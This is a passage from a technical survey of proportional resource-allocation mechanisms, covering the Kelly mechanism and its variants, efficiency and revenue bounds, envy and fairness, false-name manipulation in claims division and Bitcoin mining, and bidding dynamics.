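With a = 1, the rule is the Kelly mechanism. With a = 1/2, the rule squares the bids. Bids of 2 and 1 then count as 4 and 1, so the shares are 80% and 20%. The price of the whole resource is √5, or about 2.24, so the agents pay 1.79 and 0.45. Whenever a is below 1, an agent that gets less than the whole resource pays less than its bid.

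The formulas come from the same approach as before. The manager acts as if agent i valued a share x at b_i · x^(1−a)/(1 − a), finds the division that maximizes the total of these values, and sets the price to the slope that all the valuations share at that division.

If we call b_i^(1/a) agent i's number, shares are proportional to these numbers and the price is their sum raised to the power a. Johari and Tsitsiklis considered these rules for a of at least 1. With a below 1, the rules meet every condition of their theorem except that payoffs must be concave in the bid.

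Dropping this condition does little harm. The condition is useful because it ensures that an agent who cannot gain by a small change in its bid cannot gain by a large one either. But the same is true here for another reason. If the others' numbers add up to B, an agent that wants a share x has to pay

B^a · x/(1 − x)^a.

This cost is convex in x, so the payoff is concave in the share, though not in the bid. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if valuations are strictly increasing and differentiable.

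A price anticipator still stops raising its bid where v_i'(x_i) = p · (1 + a · x_i/(1 − x_i)). An agent with half the resource therefore stops when more of the resource is worth 2p per unit under the Kelly mechanism, but 1.25p when a = 1/4. It holds back less because a small increase in its bid now takes a lot from the other agents, so it can win more of the resource without raising the price much. The table shows the effect on the agents who value a share x at x and x/2.

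| a | Share of agent 1 | Price | Welfare | Guaranteed fraction for any agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If a is very small, a rounding error in a bid could move a large part of the resource. With a = 1/100, for example, a bid that is 1% higher counts 2.7 times as much.

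In 2004, Johari found a rule for two agents that has a uniform price and gets arbitrarily close to full efficiency, before Caragiannis and colleagues described theirs as the first such rule. Johari's rule subtracts a fixed fraction of the other agent's bid from each bid, treats negative results as zero, and applies the Kelly mechanism to the results. If the fraction is one half, the agents in the example bid 2/3 and 1/3. Their bids after the subtraction are 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so agent 1 gets the whole unit for 1/2, and welfare is 1. The efficiency loss disappears for all pairs of agents as the fraction approaches 1, but Johari's proof doesn't extend to three agents.

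### Why the loss shrinks

The proof of the guarantee follows the one for the Kelly mechanism. It is again enough to consider linear valuations in which agent 1 has the steepest slope, 1, so that the best possible welfare is 1. If agent 1 has a share x, the equilibrium condition gives the price

p = (1 − x)/(1 − (1 − a)x).

The others hold 1 − x in total, and anyone who holds something has a slope of at least p. Therefore

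welfare ≥ x + (1 − x)²/(1 − (1 − a)x).

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1/(1 + √a), where it equals (1 + 2√a)/(1 + √a)². This is Johari's formula again, now for a < 1.

Caragiannis and colleagues show that no higher guarantee is possible. In their example, as in the worst case for the Kelly mechanism, one agent has slope 1 and faces a large crowd of small agents with slopes close to 1/(1 + √a). The crowd receives a fraction √a/(1 + √a) of the resource, and each unit it receives is worth √a/(1 + √a) less than it would be to agent 1, so the loss is the square of this number. For the Kelly mechanism (a = 1), the crowd gets half the resource and values it half as much as agent 1 would, so the loss is 1/4. For a = 1/4, the crowd gets a third of the resource and values it a third less, so the loss is 1/9. Reducing a lowers both the crowd's share and the loss on each unit.

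### Is a first-price auction even better?

As a approaches 0, the highest bidder wins almost everything, and the rule approaches a first-price auction in which tied winners share the resource equally. Caragiannis and colleagues report that this auction can lose a factor of n/2 in efficiency.

In one example, each of n agents values a share x at n · x up to x = 1/n, and gains nothing from a larger share. The best division gives everyone 1/n, for a welfare of n. If only agents 1 and 2 bid, and each bids 1, they get half each and welfare is only 2.

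Whether these bids are an equilibrium depends on what tied winners pay. If each winner pays its whole bid, it pays 1 for a share worth 1 to it. A third agent who also bid 1 would gain nothing either, so nobody has a reason to change. But in the family of rules that leads to this auction, agents pay the price times their share, so the two winners pay 1/2 each. A third agent could then bid 1, get a third of the resource, which is worth 1 to it, and pay 1/3. Because it would gain 2/3, the bids are not an equilibrium. When at least three agents pay in this way, the only equilibria in the example are those in which all n agents tie, and these are efficient.

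The n/2 loss therefore comes from a payment rule that the family does not use. Some loss remains even when tied winners pay in proportion to their shares. Suppose agent 1 values a share x at x, while agent 2 needs only a tiny share, which it values at 1/2. If both bid 1, each gets half the unit for 1/2, and neither can gain by changing its bid. Welfare is 1, although almost 1.5 is possible. The auction can only split a tie equally, but the rules with a small positive a can give agent 2 the tiny share it needs and agent 1 the rest.

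### The simulations

Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated agents who learn to bid. Each agent used the Hedge algorithm, which shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more in past rounds. Bids ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Agents valued a share x at ζ · x^β, with ζ drawn at random for each agent and β set to 1, 0.75 or 0.5.

When all agents drew ζ between 0 and 1, the choice of *a* made almost no difference. These results seem to come from few draws, because average welfare with two agents and linear valuations was about 0.89, while the higher of two such random slopes averages only 0.67.

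In another set, agent 1's ζ was drawn between 0.9 and 1, and every other agent's between 0 and 0.1. Welfare was then much higher with a small a. With ten agents and linear valuations, it was 0.92 for a = 0.1, 0.88 for a = 0.25, 0.81 for a = 0.5 and 0.504 for the Kelly mechanism.

The last figure is too low to come from an equilibrium. The best possible welfare is at least 0.9 in every draw, so welfare at an equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism is at least 0.675. Two other results for the Kelly mechanism, 0.622 and 0.639, are also below 0.675.

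The coarse steps may be part of the explanation. Suppose agent 1's slope is 0.95 and the other nine agents have slopes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. At equilibrium, agent 1 bids 0.075, one other agent bids 0.007, which is less than one step, and the rest bid nothing. Welfare is then 0.88. If the nine small agents each bid two or three steps too much, averaging 0.026, agent 1's best reply is to bid 0.24 for half of the unit, and welfare falls to 0.50.

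Agents who are still learning can easily make such errors, because they lose so little from each one. Caragiannis and colleagues' test of whether bids had settled might miss these errors for the same reason, since it measures how much any agent could gain by switching to another bid, which here would be under 0.03. They also report this test only for five agents who drew ζ from the same range. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how much a small a improves on the Kelly mechanism at equilibrium, though they suggest that it limits the damage from careless small bids.

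### How much do the agents pay?

A manager who needs revenue may care about more than welfare. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with linear valuations, their rule earns at least 1/(1 + a) of what the VCG mechanism earns. For such valuations, the VCG mechanism works like a Vickrey auction of the whole unit and earns the second-highest slope. Under the new rule, the agent with the second-highest slope stops where

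its slope = p · (1 + a · x_2/(1 − x_2)).

This agent never has more than half the resource, so its slope is at most (1 + a)p, where p is the manager's revenue. The revenue is therefore at least 1/(1 + a) of that slope, which is the 50% already known for the Kelly mechanism and 80% for a = 1/4.

The same guarantee holds for any two agents with concave valuations. For n agents with identical concave valuations, it rises to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + a). Caragiannis and colleagues give no guaranteed fraction for three or more agents whose valuations are curved and differ from one another.

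In the example with valuations x and x/2, the VCG mechanism earns 0.50, the rule with a = 1/4 earns 0.47, the Sanghavi-Hajek rule earns 0.375 and the Kelly mechanism earns 0.33. The rule of Maheswaran and Basar with h(z) = z earns almost nothing, even in its efficient equilibrium, because it charges agent 1 for the loss implied by agent 2's bid, and agent 2 bids nothing. The next table compares the rules for agents who value a share x at 2√x and √x.

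| Rule | Share of agent 1 | Agent 1 pays per unit | Agent 2 pays per unit | Revenue | Welfare as a fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Sanghavi-Hajek | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 99% |
| Caragiannis and colleagues, a = 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 99% |
| Maheswaran-Basar, h(z) = z | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 100% |
| VCG | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 100% |

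The rules hardly differ in welfare here, but revenue varies by more than half. With a = 1/4, the manager earns more than under the VCG mechanism. As a approaches 0, both agents behave more like price takers, and the price rises towards 1.12. The choice between these rules may thus affect how the gains are split between the manager and the agents more than it affects their total size.

A guarantee of a fraction of the VCG mechanism's revenue can also be weak, because that revenue can be zero. If two agents each need only half of the resource, neither reduces what the other can get, so the VCG mechanism collects no revenue.

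### Charging agents different prices for their bids

A manager can also keep the Kelly mechanism and make bids cheaper for some agents than for others. Yang, Ma and Lui (2013), in *Price differentiation and control in the Kelly mechanism*, compare this to selling tickets. Agent i buys b_i tickets at a price of q_i each, and its share is its fraction of all the tickets. It stops buying where

v_i'(x_i) · (1 − x_i) = q_i · (b_1 + … + b_n).

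There is exactly one equilibrium for any set of ticket prices. By choosing the prices, the manager can bring about any division except one that gives everything to a single agent. The division is the best one if, for any two agents who hold something,

q_i / q_j = (1 − x_i) / (1 − x_j).

Agents with large shares therefore need cheaper tickets, to offset their tendency to hold back. With two agents, the condition requires both to pay the same total. In the example with 2√x and √x, agent 2's tickets must cost four times as much as agent 1's. Agent 1 then gets its efficient share of 0.8, and each agent pays 0.18, which is 0.22 per unit of the resource for agent 1 and 0.89 for agent 2. Revenue is 0.36, less than under any rule in the table.

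The manager doesn't know the best shares in advance, so Yang and colleagues designed a feedback rule. The manager watches the shares and keeps adjusting each price in proportion to

(1 − x_i)/(n − 1) − q_i/(q_1 + … + q_n).

The adjustments stop when the condition for the best division holds, and the manager never has to ask about valuations. But the analysis assumes that agents respond only to the current prices. An agent that understood the rule could temporarily buy more tickets than it wants, because a larger share now lowers its price later.

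A manager can also use ticket prices to raise revenue instead of welfare. In equilibrium, agent i pays x_i · (1 − x_i) · v_i'(x_i). For the agents who value a share x at x and x/2, the payments total 1.5 · x_1 · (1 − x_1), which is highest when each agent gets half. To get this split, the manager charges agent 2 half of agent 1's ticket price, which makes the weaker bidder compete harder. Compared with equal prices, revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.375, but welfare falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

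## In what sense is the outcome fair, and who gains by splitting or merging?

In the Kelly mechanism, equal bids get equal shares, everyone pays the same price per unit, and an agent who is slightly outbid still gets a share. These properties of bids and prices sound fair, but they don't show whether agents prefer what others got or whether the outcome is fair to agents with little money.

### What equal treatment of bids leaves out

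Under proportional allocation, agents who bid 100 and 101 get 49.8% and 50.2% of the resource, whereas an auction that gives everything to the highest bidder would give the lower bidder nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues call a fixed price per unit crucial for fairness and for regulatory reasons, and count it as an advantage over rules that charge some agents more per unit than others.

The difficulty is that valuations are amounts of money. In the example with valuations x and x/2, agent 2 may have less use for the resource than agent 1, or the resource may be equally useful to both but agent 2 is poorer, so each dollar matters twice as much to it. In the second case, agent 2's payoff in terms of usefulness is x_2 − 2b_2, which is twice x_2/2 − b_2, so the same bid is best in both cases. Agent 2 gets a third of the resource either way, and the manager can't tell from the bids which case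 it is.

If agent 2 is the poorer one, all three features are less fair than they seem. Equal bids would get equal shares, but an equal bid would be twice the sacrifice for agent 2. Both agents pay the same price of 1/3 per unit, which also hurts agent 2 twice as much. A slightly higher bid shuts nobody out, but the price can still exclude an agent. A third agent with a valuation of x/4 would bid nothing, because each unit is worth only 1/4 to it. That agent might need the resource as much as agent 1 does but have less to spend.

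A common view is that governments should deal with poverty through taxes and transfers, and that the manager of a network link should just allocate the link. This is reasonable if somebody actually makes the transfers. The manager can instead give everyone an equal token budget, which secures each agent a fair share but can lose most of the total value. The manager can also return the money it collects, which reduces envy.

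### Who envies whom

As with equal token budgets, price takers never envy one another, because each could have bought any other agent's share at the going price:

v_i(x_i) − p · x_i ≥ v_i(x_j) − p · x_j for all i and j.

Price anticipators can envy one another. In the example, agent 2's payoff is 1/18. If it received agent 1's two thirds of the unit, which it values at 1/3, and paid agent 1's bid of 2/9, its payoff would be 1/9, twice as much. Agent 2 can't achieve this by bidding, because if it matched agent 1's bid, it would get only half the unit and its payoff would fall to 1/36.

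The envy arises because a price anticipator with share x_i stops buying when more of the resource is still worth p/(1 − x_i) per unit to it. This is more than p, so everyone who holds something would like more at the going price. A small buyer sees a larger one who holds more on exactly those terms. The larger buyer wants more too, and would only lose by swapping. Envy therefore always runs from an agent with a smaller share to one with a larger share. With concave valuations, agent i can gain at most

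p · x_i/(1 − x_i) · (x_j − x_i)

by swapping with agent j. The bound is exact for linear valuations, and in the example it equals 1/18.

This amount is tiny for very small buyers. If agent 1 faces 100 agents like agent 2, each of them would gain only about 0.001 by taking agent 1's place. But the envy is extreme in relative terms, because the swap would multiply their payoffs by 101. Zhang's result that agents bidding tokens value their own shares at least 82.8% as much as anyone else's therefore has no counterpart when agents bid money.

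Other rules produce different amounts of envy. For the agents who value a share x at 2√x and √x, the table compares agent 2's payoff with the payoff it would have in agent 1's place. The second row shows the uniform-price rule that raises bids to the power 1/a.

| Rule | Agent 2's payoff | Agent 2's payoff in agent 1's place | Welfare as a fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.43 | 0.48 | 98% |
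| Uniform price, a = 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 99% |
| VCG | 0.24 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Maheswaran-Basar, h(z) = z | 0.25 | 0.53 | 100% |

The two fully efficient rules cause the most envy here because agent 2 pays more per unit than agent 1. With a = 1/4 there is no envy, since agents hold back less and agent 2 wants only slightly more than it has. But agent 2 is best off under the Kelly mechanism, where the price is lowest, even though it envies agent 1 under that rule.

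### Giving the money back

Suppose the manager divides its revenue equally among the n agents. Each agent gets back 1/n of every dollar it bids, so bidding a dollar costs it only 1 − 1/n dollars. Every agent therefore raises its bid by a factor of n/(n − 1), and the shares stay the same. In the example with valuations x and x/2, the bids double to 4/9 and 2/9, and each agent gets 1/3 back. Agent 2 ends up with a third of the unit and a net 1/9 in cash, for a payoff of 5/18.

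This is more than 1/4, its fair share, and the same holds for any number of agents. An agent can always bid the average of the others' bids, which gets it 1/n of the resource and a refund equal to its bid. Its equilibrium payoff is therefore at least v_i(1/n), which is at least v_i(1)/n for a concave valuation. An agent with little money can thus get an equal part of the resource at no net cost, provided it can pay its bid before the refund arrives.

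With two agents, the refund also removes envy. Agent 2 would get the same refund in agent 1's place, but a payoff of only 4/18. With more agents, some envy can remain, because agents with more than 1/n of the resource may still want more at the going price.

The refund leaves the manager with no revenue, so a manager who has to pay for the resource from the bids can't use it. The refund also requires the manager to know who counts as one agent.

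### The price of fairness

A manager who knows the valuations can choose a fair division directly. How much total value might this cost? According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the "price of fairness" in 2011 to answer this question. It is

(best welfare − welfare of the fair division) / best welfare.

Strategic behaviour does not cause this loss. The loss also doesn't measure how much welfare the Kelly mechanism loses when agents bid money, because that mechanism weights agents by their payments and maximises welfare when they are price takers.

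Bertsimas and his co-authors studied proportional fairness and max-min fairness. They applied max-min fairness to the fraction of its highest possible value that each agent gets, so that the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. If all n agents have the same highest possible value, the loss is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

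| Number of agents | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

An example with nine agents shows where the loss comes from. Three of them need only a third of the resource each to reach their highest value of 1, and the other six value a share x at x. The best division serves the first three completely, for a welfare of 3. The proportionally fair division is an equal split, which gives each of the first three a value of 1/3 and each of the others 1/9. Welfare is 5/3, which is 44% below the best. Under max-min fairness everyone gets a seventh of its highest value, and welfare drops to 9/7. The six agents who need a lot then take six sevenths of the resource, because the criterion gives most to those who get the least value from each unit. (The full 64% loss occurs when five agents need a fifth each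 and four need everything.)

The worst case for proportional fairness has √n agents who each need 1/√n of the resource. When √n is not a whole number, no such group exists, so the bound published in 2011 is slightly too high. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the exact maximum losses. For two agents the maximum is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, reached when one agent needs 73% of the resource and the other needs all of it. For six agents it is 33%, compared with 35% under the 2011 bound.

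These figures suit cases where values have no common unit and everybody's highest value can be set to 1. Values often do have a common unit, such as money, or years of healthy life when hospitals allocate kidneys, and the loss can then be larger. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also covers this case. If two agents' highest values are 1 and 1/2, its formulas allow a loss of up to 25% under both criteria. The example with valuations x and x/2 reaches this limit, since both criteria select the equal split, which has a welfare of 0.75. If one agent values the resource far more than all the others, the loss can come close to 1 − 1/n.

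All these figures are worst cases, and the manager can calculate the loss for its own agents if it knows their valuations. The figures show that fairness between two agents sacrifices little efficiency if their highest values are equal, but guaranteeing fairness to a hundred agents may sacrifice a lot.

### Splitting a bid and joining forces

Criteria that depend on the number of agents give each agent a reason to take part under two names. In the Kelly mechanism, the allocation depends only on the bids. If an agent splits its bid of b into two bids that add up to b, under two names, the sum of all bids stays the same, so the two names together get the same share and pay the same amount as the agent did with one bid.

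The same is true of the other uniform-price rules of Caragiannis and colleagues. Any result that an agent can achieve by bidding under several names, it can also achieve under one. With a = 1/2, for example, a bid of 2 counts as 4. Two bids of 1 count as only 2, but two bids of about 1.41 also count as 4, and since everyone pays the same price per unit, they get the same share for the same money as the single bid of 2.

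However, it still matters who decides on the bids. Suppose agent 1 values a share x at x and faces two agents who each value it at x/2. The price is 0.4, and the two smaller agents have a payoff of 0.02 each. If they merge into one firm, it bids less than the two did separately, and the outcome is the same as in the two-agent example, with a price of 0.33 and a payoff of 0.056 for the firm. Agent 1 gains even more from the merger, as its payoff rises from 0.36 to 0.44. The manager loses revenue, and so has reason to worry about cartels under the Kelly mechanism, though not about false names.

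### Why dividing claims without manipulation means dividing proportionally

Creditors of a bankrupt company can also gain by rearranging their claims. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. Constrained equal awards pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If creditor 2 transfers one unit of its claim to creditor 1, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. Creditors 1 and 2 now have 4 between them instead of 3.5, and can share the gain. Proportional division pays the two of them 3.43 both before and after the transfer, because their total depends only on the sum of their claims.

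A rule is reallocation-proof if no group can change its total by moving claims among its members. Splitting a claim means moving part of it to a name that had no claim before, and merging means moving all of it to somebody else. *Coalitional Manipulations and Generalized Proportional Rules* (Ju and Miyagawa, 2003) shows that, with at least three creditors, proportional division is the only reallocation-proof rule that pays out the whole estate, gives nothing to a creditor without a claim, and never makes a creditor pay in.

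For a single type of claim, the reasoning is short. Hold the estate and the sum of all claims fixed. If the other creditors rearrange their claims among themselves, their total stays the same, so what remains for creditor i stays the same too. Its award therefore depends only on its own claim. If it hands its entire claim c to creditor j, who had none, the pair's total must not change, so j now gets what i got before. All creditors thus face the same formula g(c). Two creditors with claims a and b must together get as much as one creditor with a claim of a + b, which means

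g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b).

Since g is never negative, it must be a straight line through zero. The awards have to add up to the estate, so each creditor gets the same fraction of its claim.

The argument fails with only two creditors, because the only group that can rearrange its claims is then both of them, and together they always get the whole estate. The condition that creditors without claims get nothing is also necessary. An equal split among a fixed list of creditors is reallocation-proof, since it doesn't depend on claims, but it pays people who are owed nothing.

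Ju and colleagues derive O'Neill's, Chun's and de Frutos's earlier characterisations of proportional division from a more general theorem. They also show that ruling out deals between pairs of creditors is enough. This makes the result more relevant in practice, since two creditors can strike a deal more easily than twenty.

### Miners with many names

False names are a particular concern for Bitcoin, a digital currency that anyone can help to run under any number of names. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to its ledger by guessing the solution to a puzzle. The first to find one gets the whole reward, so a miner's average reward is proportional to its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, ask whether another formula could do as well. They impose four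 conditions:

- Symmetry: rewards depend on hash rates and not on names.
- Budget balance: the average rewards add up to the whole reward.
- Sybil-proofness: no miner gains by dividing its hash rate among several names.
- Collusion-proofness: no group can merge and share its reward in proportion to hash rates so that every member gains.

Only the proportional rule meets all four conditions. The proof starts with miners who all have a hash rate of 1, so symmetry and budget balance give them equal rewards. It then compares one miner with a hash rate of 5 to five miners with a hash rate of 1. If the large miner got more than five times as much as a small one, the five small miners would gain by merging. If the large miner got less than that, it would gain by splitting into five. Repeating this step for each larger miner covers every possible set of hash rates.

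Rewarding miners in proportion to the squares of their hash rates encourages merging. With rates of 1, 1 and 2, the two small miners get a third of the reward between them, but half if they merge. Rewarding them in proportion to the square roots encourages splitting. If two miners each have a rate of 4, one can raise its share from a half to two thirds by splitting into four miners with a rate of 1 each. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol that could implement such rules. It collects many solutions to an easier puzzle, estimates each miner's hash rate from them, and then applies almost any formula to the estimates.

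The result depends on miners caring only about their average reward. Suppose instead that they dislike risk, and a reward of r is worth √r to them. If two miners each have a 1% chance of winning a reward of 1, that chance is worth 0.01 to each. If they merge and share the reward equally, each has a 2% chance of winning half, which is worth 0.02 × √0.5, or about 0.014. Chen and colleagues prove that when miners dislike risk, no rule that gives the whole reward to one winner can prevent both splitting and merging, unless it never pays anything. They see this as the reason most Bitcoin miners join pools.

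Miners have no reason to merge to share risk if the protocol divides every reward among them in proportion to their hash rates instead of drawing a winner. The same is true of bidders when a manager divides bandwidth or processor time in proportion to bids, but not when the manager holds a lottery with the same odds.

### Rules under which names matter

The next table shows what agents can gain under other rules. In the rows with claims, three agents claim 30, 60 and 90 out of 120. In the last two rows, one other agent bids 1.

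| Rule | What the agents do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of 120 among three | One agent registers twice | Gets 40 | Gets 60 |
| Constrained equal awards | Agent 3 splits its claim into two of 45 | Gets 45 | Gets 60 |
| Constrained equal losses | Agents 1 and 2 merge their claims | Get 50 | Get 60 |
| Sanghavi-Hajek | Two bids of 1/2 become one bid of 1 | Get 42% | Get 50% |
| Maheswaran-Basar, h(z) = z | Two bids of 1/2 become one bid of 1 | Pay 0.86 | Pay 0.69 |

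In the last row, the merger changes the payment but leaves the share at one half. An agent with a single bid of 1 pays a price per unit that rises from 1 to 2 as the sum of the bids grows. If the agent splits the bid into two halves, each half counts as a rival of the other, so both start at a price of 1.5 instead of 1. As the bid is split into more and smaller pieces, the total payment approaches 1, which is what the Kelly mechanism charges for the same bid.

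Rules that are generous to small agents thus give large agents a reason to pose as several small ones. A manager can therefore address the wealth objection by favouring small agents only if it can check who they are. A tax office or an employer can do this, but an open computer network usually can't.

The equal refund has the same weakness. In the example with valuations x and x/2, if agent 2 registers under two names, it collects two thirds of all refunds, so each dollar it bids costs it a third of a dollar. It raises its bids until it holds half the unit, and its payoff grows from 0.28 to 0.375. Agent 1's payoff falls from 0.56 to 0.375, and welfare falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

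## Do agents reach equilibrium by adjusting their bids?

The welfare guarantees for price anticipators apply at equilibrium, so they are of little use to a manager whose agents never reach it. Agents rarely know one another's valuations, so they can't compute the equilibrium in advance. But managers often allocate the same resource repeatedly, and agents can adjust their bids after each round. Whether the bids converge depends on the adjustment rule, the agents' valuations, and how many agents adjust at once.

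### What agents see and how they respond

An agent that bids b_i and receives a share x_i can work out the total of all bids, p = b_i/x_i, and so the others' total, B = p − b_i. It can then calculate the slope of its payoff, which is what it gains from bidding one more dollar:

g_i = v_i'(x_i) · (1 − x_i)/p − 1.

Researchers have mostly studied these rules:

- Best response: make the bid that would have been best against the others' last bids. b_i(t+1) is the b that maximises v_i(b/(b + B(t))) − b.
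- Online gradient descent: move the bid a step in the direction that raises the payoff. b_i(t+1) = b_i(t) + η_t · g_i(t), where η_t is the step size.
- Dual averaging: set the bid in proportion to the sum of all slopes so far. b_i(t+1) = η_t · (g_i(1) + … + g_i(t)).

If the last two formulas give a bid outside the permitted range, the agent bids the nearest limit.

An agent's regret is the total payoff that the best fixed bid would have earned, minus the total it actually earned:

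regret = max over b of Σ u_i(b, B(t)) − Σ u_i(b_i(t), B(t)).

A bidding rule is "no-regret" if regret per round goes to zero whatever the other agents do. Online gradient descent and dual averaging have this property with suitable step sizes. Best response does not, because an agent that responds to the others' bids from the last round can choose the wrong bid every time if they keep changing theirs.

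### Best responses with two agents

If agent i values a share x at v_i · x and the other agents' bids total B, its best response is to bid √(v_i · B) − B, or zero if B is above v_i. Suppose the two agents who value a share x at x and x/2 both start by bidding 0.25 and then respond simultaneously.

| Round | Agent 1's bid | Agent 2's bid | Share of agent 1 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
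| 1 | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.112 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.112 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Equilibrium | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Near the equilibrium, when agent 2 changes its bid slightly, agent 1 moves its own bid half as far in the same direction. When agent 1 changes its bid slightly, agent 2 moves its own bid a quarter as far in the opposite direction. An error in either bid therefore shrinks to an eighth of its size and changes sign every two rounds.

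If agent 2's valuation has slope s instead of 1/2, the factor is (1 − s)²/(4s). When agent 1 values the resource more than 5.83 times as much as agent 2 does, the factor is above 1 and errors grow. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, find the same threshold. Above it, bids spiral away from the equilibrium until they settle into a cycle.

*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) gives an example in which two agents take turns adjusting their bids and the bids cycle. When valuations are linear, the Kelly mechanism becomes a type of Tullock contest called a lottery contest. In the example, one agent values a share x of the resource at x, and the other values it at x/10. An agent whose opponent bids zero has no best response, so it bids 0.000001.

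| Who has just moved | Agent 1's bid | Agent 2's bid | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.000001 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| Agent 1 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Agent 2 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Agent 1 | 0.132 | 0.024 | 0.86 |
| Agent 2 | 0.132 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agents raise their bids in response to each other until agent 1 bids more than the whole unit is worth to agent 2. Agent 2 then drops out, agent 1 cuts its bid to almost nothing, and the cycle starts again. Welfare averages 0.74 over the cycle, just below the guaranteed three quarters, compared with 0.92 at equilibrium.

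Ghosh and Goldberg report that bids converged in their simulations whenever the ratio of the valuations was below 6.25. This can't be right for ratios between 5.83 and 6.25, because the equilibrium is unstable there. With a ratio of 6, bids that start near the equilibrium drift slowly into a large cycle.

Identical agents are much better at reaching equilibrium if they take turns. If two agents both value a share x at x and one bids 0.1, the next three best responses are 0.216, 0.2488 and 0.249999, which approach the equilibrium bid of 0.25. With three or more identical agents who move one at a time in random order, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that the number of moves needed to converge grows only slightly faster than the number of agents. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the convergence result to contests in which each extra unit of effort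 costs more than the last.

Identical agents can still fail to reach equilibrium if they all adjust their bids at once. Ten agents who value a share x at x each bid 0.09 at equilibrium. If they all bid 10% too much, each one's best response is 0.053. The price is then so low that they all bid 0.214, and in the next round nobody bids. The bids swing this way because each agent responds as if the other nine bids would stay the same.

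### Taking smaller steps

Agents can avoid this by moving only part of the way to their best response. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, first study agents who adjust continuously:

rate of change of b_i = (best response of agent i) − b_i.

Each agent's possible gain from switching to its best response can be measured as a fraction of its value for the whole resource. The sum of these gains shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), however different the agents are, so the bids converge to the equilibrium.

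Agents who adjust their bids in discrete rounds also converge if their steps are small enough and there is a positive minimum bid. The steps may have to be smaller when there are more agents or their valuations differ more. Suppose the bids of the ten identical agents are all off by the same small amount. If each agent moves a third of the way to its best response every round, the error shrinks by a third per round. If each moves half of the way, the error grows by half.

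In fictitious play, each agent responds to the average of the others' past bids instead of their latest ones. New rounds change the averages less and less, which has the same effect as shrinking steps. Elkind and colleagues prove that both the average bids and the bids themselves converge if there is a positive minimum bid. They leave open whether the discrete versions converge without a minimum bid.

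Gradient steps can also be too large. Cheung and colleagues study n identical agents who use a constant step size and start from the same bid. If each agent values the whole resource at 1, a step size of 3(n − 1)/n² or more makes the bids chaotic, so that a tiny change in the starting bid can lead to completely different bids later. This threshold is always three times the equilibrium bid, so although it falls as n grows, large markets are not necessarily more prone to chaos. With two agents, the equilibrium bid is 0.25, but a step size of 0.75 takes a bid of 0.1 to 1.225 in one round. Only a reckless agent would keep adjusting like this, though Cheung and colleagues argue that firms in a hurry to raise profits may do so.

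### Averages that converge when bids may not

Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) prove in *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* that if valuations are linear and each agent uses any no-regret learning rule, not necessarily the same one, then each agent's average bid and average payoff converge to their equilibrium values, though bids in individual rounds may keep changing.

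The argument relies on two properties of linear valuations. Divide each agent's payoff by its v_i. Since the shares add up to 1, the payoffs then add up to

1 − (b_1/v_1 + … + b_n/v_n).

This sum is linear in the bids, so its average over all rounds equals its value at the average bids. The second property is that an agent's share from a fixed bid falls more and more slowly as the others bid more. A fixed bid therefore earns, on average, at least as much against varying bids as it would against their average.

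An agent without regret thus earns, on average, at least as much as its best response to the others' average bids would earn. Summing over all agents shows that the total payoff at the average bids is at least the total payoff from best responses to them. No agent can do better than its best response, so every agent's average bid is a best response to the others' average bids, which makes the average bids an equilibrium.

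Welfare is the sum of payoffs and bids, so average welfare also converges to its equilibrium level. For linear valuations, no-regret agents are therefore guaranteed three quarters of the optimal welfare in the limit, whereas the general guarantee for such agents is only one half.

Some learning rules require even less information, because agents learn from their own payoffs alone, without calculating slopes. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) and *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) both use proportional auctions as an example of games in which agents can learn this way.

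### Logarithmic valuations

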